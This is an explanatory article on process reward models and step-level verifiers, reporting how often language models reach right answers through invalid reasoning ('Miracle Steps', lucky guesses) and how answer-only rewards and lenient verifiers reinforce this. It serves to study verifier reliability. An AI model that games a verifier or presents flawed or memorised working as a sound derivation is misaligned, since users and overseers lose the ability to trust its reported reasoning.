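# Process reward models and step-level verifiers that accept flawed reasoning

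## What does a step verifier do, and when does it accept flawed reasoning?

A language model that solves a mathematics problem or writes a program usually writes out its reasoning in steps before it gives a result. A step-level verifier is a second model, or some other procedure, that judges these steps one by one. Engineers use the judgements to pick the best of several finished solutions, to decide which partial solution the policy (the model that writes the solutions) should continue, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. The best-known step-level verifier is the process reward model (PRM), which scores each step by how likely it is to be correct.

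Verifiers sometimes reject a sound step or accept a wrong one. False acceptance is usually more harmful, because the system may then choose, continue or reward a flawed solution.

### Where step supervision came from

The easiest way to judge a solution is to compare its final answer with a known one, but this ignores the reasoning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind set out to measure what is lost by ignoring it, using GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems. They were most interested in reasoning errors in solutions whose final answers are correct. A teacher can easily discard worked examples that end in the wrong answer, but can't use the same check to find bad working that ends in the right one.

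They therefore measured how often a model got the answer wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one step that human annotators judged wrong. A model trained only on whether its final answers were right gave wrong answers on 23.5% of the test problems, and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions did so on a similar share, 22.3%. Among solutions with right answers, however, annotators found wrong steps in 19.8% of the answer-trained model's and 11.4% of the imitating model's. These shares are rough, since the 19.8% falls to 7.9% if both annotators had to see the mistake and rises to 31.7% if one was enough.

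To reduce these errors, Uesato and colleagues tried supervising the steps themselves. Annotators labelled 9,856 steps across 1,560 solutions, and a PRM was trained on these labels. When it chose among samples from the model trained by imitation, the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning fell to 3.5%. An outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained only on final answers, lowered it to 4.4%, so at this scale the step labels added little beyond what noise could explain. The ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on, though Uesato and colleagues warned that this might be a quirk of the dataset.

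In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for step labels. On MATH, a dataset of competition problems, their verifier with step supervision did significantly better than the one with outcome supervision. They released their human labels as PRM800K, which is still the most widely used dataset of its kind according to *ScalePRM* (2025). *ScalePRM* also notes that PRM800K took 800,000 human judgements to cover only 12,000 problems. The amount of human work required explains why many later verifiers learned from other labels. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), most step labels now come either from human annotators or from sampled continuations (letting a model finish the solution several times and counting the right answers), while a smaller line of work takes them from formal tools such as the proof assistant Isabelle.

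### What each verifier takes in and gives out

Four kinds of verifier come up throughout the literature, and papers do not always keep their names apart.

| Verifier | Input | Output | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model (PRM) | The problem, the earlier steps and the current step | One score per step | The current step is probably correct |
| Outcome reward model (ORM) | The problem and a whole solution | One score per solution | The final answer is probably correct |
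| Value model | The problem and the steps so far | One score per step | The policy will probably reach the correct answer from here |
| Generative verifier | The problem and a solution | A written examination, then verdicts on the steps or the whole | The examination found no error |

In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), the process reward model (PRM) scores each step based on the problem, the previous steps and the step itself. To build a PRM, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues replaced the part of a language model that predicts the next word with two layers that output a number at the end of each step (*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025).

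A step verifier scores each step, and a threshold determines which scores are accepted. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.5 and takes the first step that scores below it as the location of the error. A wrong step that scores 0.40 fails at that threshold but would pass at 0.3. The rate of false acceptance therefore depends on both the verifier and the threshold.

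A PRM and a value model are easy to confuse because both score every step between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a PRM, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts what the step will lead to. The two scores can differ widely. A valid step in a hard proof may have a low value because the policy cannot continue from it, while a wrong step may have a high value because it happens not to affect the answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that some papers nonetheless define a PRM as a value function. An ORM can also act as a value model. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict the final outcome after every step, so its prediction partway through a solution estimates the chance of success.

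Generative verifiers, by contrast, produce text. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) cast reward modelling as next-word prediction, the task that language models already perform. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes the appeal of this approach as the model's ability to give a rationale along with its reward. A reader can then inspect the grounds for a verdict, which a score such as 0.93 does not provide on its own.

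All four are learned models, and their verdicts are predictions. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts PRMs with checks that a program runs on each step, such as testing whether an operation received and returned the declared type of data. These checks need no labelled steps. A PRM, by contrast, can still be gamed by the policy it is supposed to supervise. However, most work on PRMs concerns solutions written in ordinary mathematical prose, which has no declared types to test.

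### From step scores to a chosen solution

In best-of-n selection, the policy generates n solutions to one problem, the verifier scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Zhang and colleagues used eight solutions per problem. Uesato and colleagues used 96 and added up the scores of solutions that shared an answer before choosing. This worked slightly better than taking the top-scoring solution.

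A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and the system usually combines those scores by taking their minimum, their product, or the last score alone. Suppose solution A has four steps that score 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.97, and the third step is wrong. Solution B is sound but less fluent, and its four steps each score 0.80. The minimum (0.40 for A, 0.80 for B) and the product (0.33 for A, 0.41 for B) both rank B higher, but the last score (0.97 for A, 0.80 for B) ranks the flawed solution higher.

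| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Best-of-2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 | B |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.41 | B |
| Last score | 0.97 | 0.80 | A |

Here the PRM correctly gave the bad step by far the lowest score, but the last-score rule uses only the final step's score, so the system still selects the flawed solution. A system can thus accept flawed reasoning even when its verifier gives the flawed step a low score.

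The product, however, penalizes long solutions, because every extra step lowers it. A sound solution of 22 steps that score 0.95 each has a product of 0.32 and would rank below solution A. The minimum does not fall with every step, but it depends on a single score, so one mistakenly low step score can give a good solution a low overall score.

The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. Zhang and colleagues argue that the product and the minimum are both reasonable if each score is the probability that its own step is correct. If the model learned from sampled continuations, each score instead estimates the chance of eventual success. Those estimates depend on one another, so multiplying them makes little sense, and the last one takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues add that a PRM used this way has drifted from its original purpose.

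### False acceptance and false rejection

A verdict on a step can turn out in four ways.

| | Verifier accepts the step | Verifier rejects the step |
|---|---|---|
| **The step is correct** | Correct acceptance | False rejection |
| **The step is wrong** | False acceptance | Correct rejection |

The same table applies to whole solutions. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong steps the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct steps it rejects. A verifier can bring the first to zero by rejecting every step, or the second to zero by accepting every step, so either rate means little without the other.

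The two mistakes also do different harm. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that a false rejection discards a good step and mostly just makes the search longer. A false acceptance can send the policy down a wrong branch, and in training it can reinforce the bad reasoning. The argument holds best where generating more samples takes little compute. If the policy finds a sound solution only once in a hundred attempts, rejecting that solution also does serious harm, because finding another may take many more attempts.

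Papers use "false positive" differently, so readers should check which class each paper calls positive. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* treats "correct" as positive, so a false positive there is a wrong step that the verifier accepted. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gives the label 1, positive, to reasoning that contains an error, so a false positive is sound reasoning that the verifier flagged, and false acceptances are called false negatives. Other papers use "false positive" for a solution that has the right answer but flawed reasoning, whether or not a verifier has checked it.

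### Why benchmarks stop at the first error

Counting false acceptances requires labeling which steps are wrong, and this becomes hard after the first mistake. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a step computes x = 2 instead of x = 3, and the following steps apply valid algebra to the wrong value. Those later steps could be labeled correct because each follows from the one before, or incorrect because they all depend on the wrong value.

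Researchers treat the steps after an error in different ways. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake, defined as a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. They then labelled that step and everything after it as incorrect. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) follows the same rule when it tests a verifier. Zhang and colleagues deleted the steps after an error from their training data to avoid confusing the model. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the solution up to each step instead of the step itself, so once an error appears, every longer portion of the solution is also labelled erroneous. These choices affect the error rates. If every step after an error counts as wrong, a verifier commits a false acceptance each time it approves a line of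 valid algebra based on a false premise, and one early mistake can lead to ten false acceptances.

ProcessBench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, avoids the problem by testing only whether a verifier can find the earliest error. It has 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to Olympiad level, and for each one the verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Its main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on fully correct ones. A verifier that accepts everything gets 100% on the correct solutions, 0% on the flawed ones and an F1 of zero. A verifier fails on a flawed solution if it flags a step too late, which means it accepted the first wrong step, or too early, which means it rejected a sound one. Accuracy on flawed solutions is therefore not exactly one minus the false acceptance rate.

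Even experts can disagree about where the first error in a solution occurs. The annotators had doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and access to the reference solutions. On problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources, the first three annotators agreed on 80.1% of the solutions in the correct group but only 47.8% of those in the flawed group. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of five annotators could agree, so the remaining solutions are less ambiguous than those a verifier would typically encounter in use. PRM800K also allowed for ambiguity by letting annotators label a step 0, between 1 for correct and −1 for incorrect. Zheng and colleagues counted steps labelled 0 as correct when they trained a PRM on that dataset.

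The convention of labelling every step after the first error as incorrect works less well now that models write long chains of reasoning in which they correct their own mistakes. Under this convention, even the step that fixes the error is labelled incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labelling a later step as incorrect if it builds on the mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts afresh without error.

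### Two wrong steps

One of the solutions in ProcessBench tackles the problem of finding the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. It begins well. Cosine repeats every 360 degrees, so cos 568° = cos 208°. The next step claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and concludes that cos 208° = cos(−28°). The identity is false, because the right-hand side should carry a minus sign: cos 208° is about −0.88 and cos(−28°) about +0.88. The step after that turns cos(−28°) into cos 28°, which is perfectly true and leads towards the wrong answer, 28. (The right answer is 152, since cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°).)

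A verifier has to detect that a familiar-looking formula is missing a minus sign. Zheng and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from 2024, to find the first error, and they print its output. The model listed several related identities, expressed uncertainty about them, and then tested the claim with θ = 30°. The two sides are √3/2 and −√3/2, so the claim fails, and the model correctly identified the step with the error. A PRM that outputs only a score cannot write out such a test.

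A check of the final answer would also have shown that this solution was wrong, but not where it went wrong. Such a check can't catch an invalid step when the final answer is right. In an old schoolroom joke, a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6 above and the 6 below, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the step is invalid, because the same step turns 16/63 into 1/3 when its value is close to 1/4. Mathematicians call this an anomalous cancellation, and it works for only a handful of two-digit fractions.

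The four verifiers should judge this solution differently. An ORM should give it a high score because the ORM learned to predict only whether the answer is correct, and it is. A value model should also give the cancelling step a high score, because a policy that has written 1/4 will almost certainly finish with 1/4. Both scores are right for what these models predict. A PRM should give the step a score near zero, and a generative verifier should explain that digits can't be cancelled as if they were factors. But if the PRM was trained on labels that record only whether a solution reached the right answer, the step would have been labelled correct in its training data. Zheng and colleagues found right answers with faulty working in all four of their problem sets, and more often on the harder problems.

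## How often is a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning, and what happens when it is rewarded?

ProcessBench, the source of the cosine example, also counts right answers with faulty working. Zheng and colleagues took problems from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two at olympiad level. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because models divide their working into steps very differently, another model re-split every solution into steps of comparable size, and the researchers dropped the few solutions whose final answer changed in the process. Half of the 3,400 solutions have right answers.

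At least three experts read each solution, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% on which no three agreed. Among the solutions with right answers, they found this many errors:

| Source | Solutions with the right answer | With an error in the reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

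Every model showed the same rise with difficulty, and none did notably worse than the others.

These figures depend on what counts as an error. The experts also marked missing justifications as errors, so a solution that spots a true pattern but never proves it counts the same as one that states a false identity. Discarding solutions the experts disagreed on probably lowered the figures, because the disputes were mostly over flawed solutions. Three experts had to name the same first wrong step in a flawed solution, but they only had to agree that a sound one had no errors.

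### Reasoning models of 2025

The twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, before most developers trained models to reason at length. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined two open models that were trained to do so, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both by reinforcement learning on final answers. On 146 competition problems with a definite answer, the models got 117 right. Graduate students in mathematics with competition experience checked the working and judged it sound in 58 of the 117, or 49.6%.

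The result varied with the source of the problem. The working was sound in 28 of 52 right answers from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, 30 of 52 from a public training dataset called OpenMathReasoning, and none of 13 from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). (The text of the paper gives 57.7% as the flawed share for OpenMathReasoning, but its table gives that figure as the sound share, and only the table fits the totals.)

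*Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), a manual analysis of 455 problems shortlisted for the IMO, concludes that scoring by final answer grossly overestimates reasoning ability. According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), which repeats its figures, only 12.5% of o1's right answers and 14.3% of o3-mini's came with a fully correct solution, and none of DeepSeek-R1's did. Those percentages match one in eight and one in seven, so they may come from very few right answers. IMO problems are also an extreme case, because their answers are often easy to guess (a typical one is "f(n) = n") and nearly all the difficulty lies in the proof. A right answer to such a problem is weak evidence of sound reasoning, but this may not be true of problems whose answers are harder to guess.

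Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a small test on newer models in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. The version published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, is credited to Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026). The test used 32 questions that a small model had sometimes answered correctly, but only ever by flawed reasoning. Larger models each answered every question once, and human annotators read the results.

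| Model | Right answers | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 |

The researchers picked these questions because they tend to elicit shortcuts, so the table doesn't measure how often this happens on ordinary questions. The annotators found o4-mini's working so terse that they sometimes struggled to judge it. Still, GPT-5 got four answers right for the wrong reasons on questions it could mostly solve. The literature appears to have no comparable hand-checked rate for 2026 models.

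### Drawing more samples

Sampling several solutions could help, since one correct answer may have sound working even if the others don't. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked this by hand in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. They tested general Llama models and Qwen models specialised in mathematics on 100 problems each from MATH and Omni-MATH, and on 90 from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. They selected solutions by best-of-n, by a vote weighted with a reward model's scores, and by PRM-guided tree searches.

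They compared two accuracies for the selected solutions. Automatic accuracy counts every solution whose answer matches the reference. Manual accuracy also requires that annotators find no skipped reasoning, logical error, calculation error or misunderstood concept. This standard is milder than ProcessBench's because the annotators could ignore minor slips that did not affect the answer.

Both accuracies generally rose with the number of samples, but the gap between them remained, and the correct answers were no better reasoned. The share of correct answers with flawed reasoning again rose with difficulty. Specialisation mattered more than size. On AIME, this share was lower for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model than for a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which more often skipped steps or made logical errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not test models that reason at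 length, so their result may not apply to such models.

Flawed solutions inflated Pass@N more than the other measures. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of N samples has the right answer, and researchers often treat it as the upper limit on what a perfect verifier could achieve. Suppose a policy never solves a problem soundly but reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning once in a hundred attempts. With 256 samples, the largest number in the study, it has a 92% chance of passing, even though a perfect verifier of reasoning would have no valid solution to select. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of Pass@N over best-of-n shrank considerably when annotators checked the reasoning.

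### How wrong reasoning arrives at the right answer

To study why models reach right answers through flawed reasoning, Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The trained model then wrote four solutions to each of 170 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed solutions reached right answers, and four human annotators checked the solutions and revised the list, which ended up with six types.

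| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero, when it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and declaring a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | Working that makes no sense, then suddenly the correct value | 21 |
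| Unverified assumptions | Assuming a triangle is equilateral, when the largest one happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding x = −5 instead of 5, when the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

Some types of invalid reasoning are much more serious than others. One added line would fix a forgotten check that x is not zero, but a numerical coincidence usually means that the method is wrong.

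In one problem from the study, the model reached the correct answer by coincidence. Each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The model worked backwards but counted each operation as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six and answered (−7, −1). This is correct because every two rounds return the point to its original position, but the model did not identify this property. With five rounds instead of six, the same miscounting would very likely have produced a wrong answer.

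Miracle Steps raise a different suspicion, that the model already had the answer. In an example from the annotation guide, a wrong equation gives x = −827, and the next line states the correct answer, x = 73. To test this suspicion, Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the dataset. They included it for 83% of problems whose solutions had Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other types of flaw.

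Mang and colleagues conclude that the model probably memorised some answers in pretraining, where the data may have included the questions with their solutions. The problems are too hard for the model to solve without working through them, since it solves fewer than 20% of the competition problems in one attempt even with full working. Random guessing can't explain the result either, because 64 random guesses at an AIME answer would include the right one only about 6% of the time.

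Informed guessing remains a serious alternative to memorisation as an explanation. For one 2024 AIME question, the candidate answers that Mang and colleagues print include 1012, 506 and 1518, which are a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2024, a number in the question. The correct answer, 809, is close to two fifths of 2024. This looks more like a model trying simple fractions of that number than recalling the answer. The annotated sample also had only 21 Miracle Steps, so the comparison of 83% with 63% probably rests on few problems, and Mang and colleagues call the link to memorisation correlational. Under either explanation, the model can often reach the answer without the derivation it writes down.

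### What an answer-only reward reinforces

Suppose that when a model writes a full derivation for a hard problem, it reaches the right answer in only 20% of attempts, because one slip in a long calculation spoils the result. When it writes a few lines of confused working and then gives a half-remembered answer, it is right 60% of the time. If only the answer counts, the second approach gets three times as much reward on average, and training makes it more frequent. Because the reward applies to the whole solution, it makes the invalid step more likely along with the valid ones. The effect can be strongest on the hardest problems, where a flawed solution may be the only one in a batch that is rewarded.

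The same thing happens without reinforcement learning when developers collect model-written solutions, keep those with correct answers and train the next model on them. If the 52 correct answers that Guo and colleagues drew from OpenMathReasoning problems are typical, about 42% of the solutions kept would contain flawed reasoning.

The earliest measurements of how often models reach correct answers through invalid reasoning come from 2022, when Uesato and colleagues had annotators read 200 correct answers from each of ten models on grade-school math problems. In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and a model trained on final answers had to calculate how many he uses in two days. It correctly answered 12, but its reason for multiplying by two was that "there are 2 days in a day". Because the reward depended only on the final answer, nothing in training discouraged this reasoning.

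Uesato and colleagues then varied the reward, using an outcome reward model (ORM) to choose among the samples in all but one case. When the policy learned directly from final answers, 12.4% of its right answers contained a wrong step. When it learned from ORM scores, the share was 5.5%, a drop they attribute to the ORM's agreement with the human step labels. The reward made little difference among policies that had first learned to imitate human-written solutions: the share was 3.7% with final answers, 3.4% with an ORM, and 3.8% with a PRM, which also chose among the samples in that case.

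The evidence that answer-only rewards cause new flaws is weaker. When a majority vote, rather than a reward model, chose the answer, adding reinforcement on final answers to the policy trained on human solutions lowered wrong answers from 22.3% to 20.2%. The flawed share rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is well within the noise. The 12.4% above is also uncertain, since disagreements between annotators leave a range from 2.1% to 22.8%. These results suggest that an answer-only reward leaves flawed reasoning in place, and that a reward that responds to the steps can remove some of it, at least when the policy has not first learned from human-written solutions.

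### Rewarding the reasoning with a rubric

Mang and colleagues tried such a reward on a current model. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, with specific requirements, such as checking that a divisor is not zero or linking each step to the one before. The scheme had to accept any valid method, so that solutions would not lose points for departing from the reference. Gemini then marked many sample solutions, and a second four-billion-parameter model learned to reproduce its marks. This model, the rubric reward model, replaced the answer check in training, and everything else stayed the same.

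On AIME 2024, verified Pass@1024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 samples has both the right answer and sound reasoning, rose from 26.7% with the answer reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the reasoning was sound, and it had also written the marking schemes and marked the training examples. The gaps that Mang and colleagues report imply that Pass@1024 on answers alone also rose, from about 58% to about 84%.

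To test Gemini as a judge, human annotators also assessed 859 solutions with correct answers. They found flawed reasoning in 304 of them, and Gemini accepted only 9 of these. Gemini was stricter than the annotators overall, since it also rejected 93 of the 555 solutions they considered sound.

A false acceptance rate of 3% matters when one success in 1,024 samples is enough. If a problem has 50 right answers, all reached by flawed reasoning, and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 78%. The absolute percentages may therefore be too high. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because Gemini accepted 8 of 152 flawed solutions from the answer-trained model and 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model, so its mistakes should have favoured the answer-trained one. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each counts for more than three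 percentage points.

Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50 in Gemini's count, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. These counts exclude flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected them. They therefore measure the rubric's effect only on the cases it could detect.

Human annotators found a more modest improvement. They identified flawed reasoning in 37.7% of the answer-trained model's correct answers (152 of 403) and 33.5% of the rubric-trained model's (153 of 457). The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304.

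Part of the reason is that errors that don't affect the outcome rose from 67 to 118. The rubric-trained model writes longer solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. On the problem of the moving point, it proved that two rounds restore every point and correctly concluded that six do too. It then added an unnecessary check and miscalculated one coordinate in it. The argument is complete, but under the annotators' rules the solution counts as flawed, just like the one that miscounted the rounds. The share of flawed solutions can therefore stay almost the same even when the reasoning improves considerably.

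### Lucky guesses outside competition mathematics

Most of this evidence comes from competition problems. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extended it to university mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. (This is a different team from Wang, Yang and colleagues.) The team started with more than seven million problems from textbooks and examinations, used language models to remove ambiguous questions and doubtful reference answers, and had several reasoning models solve the remaining problems. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then judged each solution eight times. The benchmark keeps only the solutions that received split verdicts.

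Eighteen experts gave each of about 2,530 solutions two labels. The first records whether the final answer is right, and the second records whether it is both right and reached by sound reasoning. In the team's simplest example, a model calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for its circumference, 2πr. The result, 4π, is correct, but the formula would give the wrong area for any other radius.

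A separate subset contains "lucky guesses", which are correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. Verifiers built to compare answers catch between 5% and 12% of the flaws in it. Wang, Guo and colleagues report that 16.98% of responses are lucky guesses, but this is probably not the rate in ordinary use. The accuracies they publish for the subset are all multiples of 1/429, which suggests that it contains 429 solutions. That is 16.98% of about 2,527, almost exactly the size of the filtered benchmark. The 16.98% therefore seems to describe solutions selected for being hard to judge.

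They also trained two models with and without a check on the reasoning, using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge in both cases. Without the check, a solution earned the reward if its answer was right. With it, the judge also had to accept the reasoning. They scored the trained models on other benchmarks, mostly by final answer.

| Model and reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | SuperGPQA | Average of seven benchmarks |
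|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 21.0% | 18.7% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, answer and reasoning | 29.6% | 22.4% | 31.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, answer only | 28.9% | 21.6% | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, answer and reasoning | 37.1% | 30.7% | 31.6% | 47.1% |

In 2022, supervising the reasoning did little to improve the answers of Uesato and colleagues' models. It clearly improved those of Wang, Guo and colleagues' models, perhaps because lucky guesses are more common on harder problems and rewarding them reinforces methods that fail on other problems. The exception was SuperGPQA, a collection of questions from graduate disciplines, on which the larger model lost almost ten points. Wang, Guo and colleagues do not explain this loss, but it is a reason for caution about rewarding reasoning in fields where the judge may be less reliable.

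### What answer checks do well

Checking only the final answer is still useful. It takes little work, and persuasive reasoning can't make the check accept a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues found that supervising answers took one to four tokens of human-written text per question, against hundreds for full solutions, and produced nearly the same accuracy. They recommend it where the evaluation is reliable and complete. They also expected it to suit mathematics, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. The ProcessBench figures support this expectation on grade-school problems, where 3.5% of correct answers came from flawed reasoning, but not on olympiad problems.

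A learned check on the reasoning is easier to game than a check on the answer, and it also makes mistakes. Of the solutions to which the rubric reward model gave full marks, 17.6% were flawed. Answer checks make mistakes too, especially with answers that aren't whole numbers, but these can be harmless in comparison. In the circle example, a rule-based checker rejects the answer only because the model wrote "4pi" instead of "4π".

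People who only want the answer still have some reason to care about the steps. Uesato and colleagues let their systems decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident. The error rate on the rest fell about fivefold for policies trained on human solutions, but only threefold for the policy trained on final answers. The researchers suggest that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when sound steps and right answers tend to occur together, though they did not test this explanation.

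Researchers can also make the answer check more informative by choosing problems on which shortcuts fail. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) presents OlymMATH, a benchmark built on this principle. On one of its optimisation problems, a model assumed without proof that the best solution was symmetric. That guess would have been right on many competition problems, but here it gave 3081 instead of 2625, so comparing the final answers was enough to catch the error.

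## How many wrong steps do trained verifiers accept?

When a shortcut leads to the right answer, only a verifier that examines the steps can catch it. Researchers have measured how often trained verifiers catch two kinds of error. Natural errors, such as those in ProcessBench, are ones that models made while trying to solve a problem. Planted errors are ones that researchers added to sound solutions, so they know where the errors are. Most of the verifiers tested on both kinds date from 2024 and early 2025.

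### Reading a ProcessBench score

ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must locate the first wrong step, and on sound ones, where it must accept every step. Zhang and colleagues report that their 2025 PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, correctly judged 68.0% of the flawed MATH solutions and 90.4% of the sound ones. The harmonic mean is 2 × 68.0 × 90.4 / (68.0 + 90.4) = 77.6, a little below the ordinary average of 79.2. The difference grows when a verifier does well on only one group. Accuracies of 4% and 95% have an ordinary average of 49.5 but a harmonic mean of 7.7.

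A verifier can also fail on a flawed solution by rejecting a correct step before the first error, so an accuracy of 68% doesn't mean that it accepted the error in the other 32%. If the first error is in step 5 and the verifier rejects step 3, it fails on that solution whatever its verdict on step 5. The 32% is therefore only an upper limit on how often it accepts the first error.

A verifier's accuracy on sound solutions gives some idea of which failure is more common. These are results from Zhang and colleagues on OlympiadBench problems:

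| Verifier | Flawed solutions, first error located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 7.4% | 93.8% | 13.7 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 25.7% | 18.0% | 21.2 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 15.0% | 71.1% | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.7% | 85.5% | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 67.9% | 82.0% | 74.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd and EurusPRM-Stage2 both have a low F1, but the first is far too lenient and the second far too strict. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd rarely rejects any step of a sound solution, so it probably rarely rejects a step too early in a flawed one, and nearly all its failures must be false acceptances. EurusPRM-Stage2 rejects at least one step in 82% of sound solutions, so many of its failures on flawed solutions are probably early rejections.

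Zhang and colleagues also tested an outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained to judge whole solutions, by having it score each partial solution. Its average F1 for finding wrong steps was 38.9 over the four problem sources, higher than that of seven of the eleven PRMs they tested. The ORM had 72 billion parameters and most of the PRMs had seven or eight billion, so its size may have helped.

### Flawed reasoning behind right answers

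ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that have the right answer but an error in the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the first error in these solutions. Their average weights the four problem sources equally, while the column for all 521 solutions, calculated from their percentages, weights every solution equally.

| PRM | Average of the four sources | All 521 solutions | GSM8K (7) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) |
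|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 3.8% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 11.4% | 10.0% | 14.3% | 13.8% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.9% | 14.0% | 14.3% | 12.8% | 13.7% | 14.7% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 27.8% | 16.5% | 57.1% | 26.6% | 14.3% | 13.1% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.4% | 21.5% | 42.9% | 27.7% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 38.2% | 33.4% | 42.9% | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
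| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 55.7% | 42.9% | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 65.6% | 28.6% | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% |

The seven GSM8K solutions make up a quarter of the average, so each one moves it by 3.6 points, while each Omni-MATH solution moves it by 0.1. Of the two best PRMs, the 72B version located two of the seven GSM8K errors and the 7B version located three. As a result, the 72B version leads by only 4 points in the average, compared with 10 points over all 521 solutions. The weighting also raises Skywork-PRM-7B's average, because that model located four of the seven GSM8K errors.

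Even the 72B version failed to locate the first error in about a third of these solutions. Most of the other PRMs failed in more than three quarters of them.

Some PRMs found the first error less often when the flawed solution had a right answer. Skywork-PRM-7B located it in 43.8% of all flawed MATH solutions but in 26.6% of those with right answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd, which was trained on labels based on final answers, the share fell from 18.9% to 9.6%. The last three PRMs in the table did about equally well on both groups, though on OlympiadBench they scored between 4 and 7 points lower when the answer was right. These three were trained on step labels that human annotators or a language model had checked.

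### Errors planted in sound solutions

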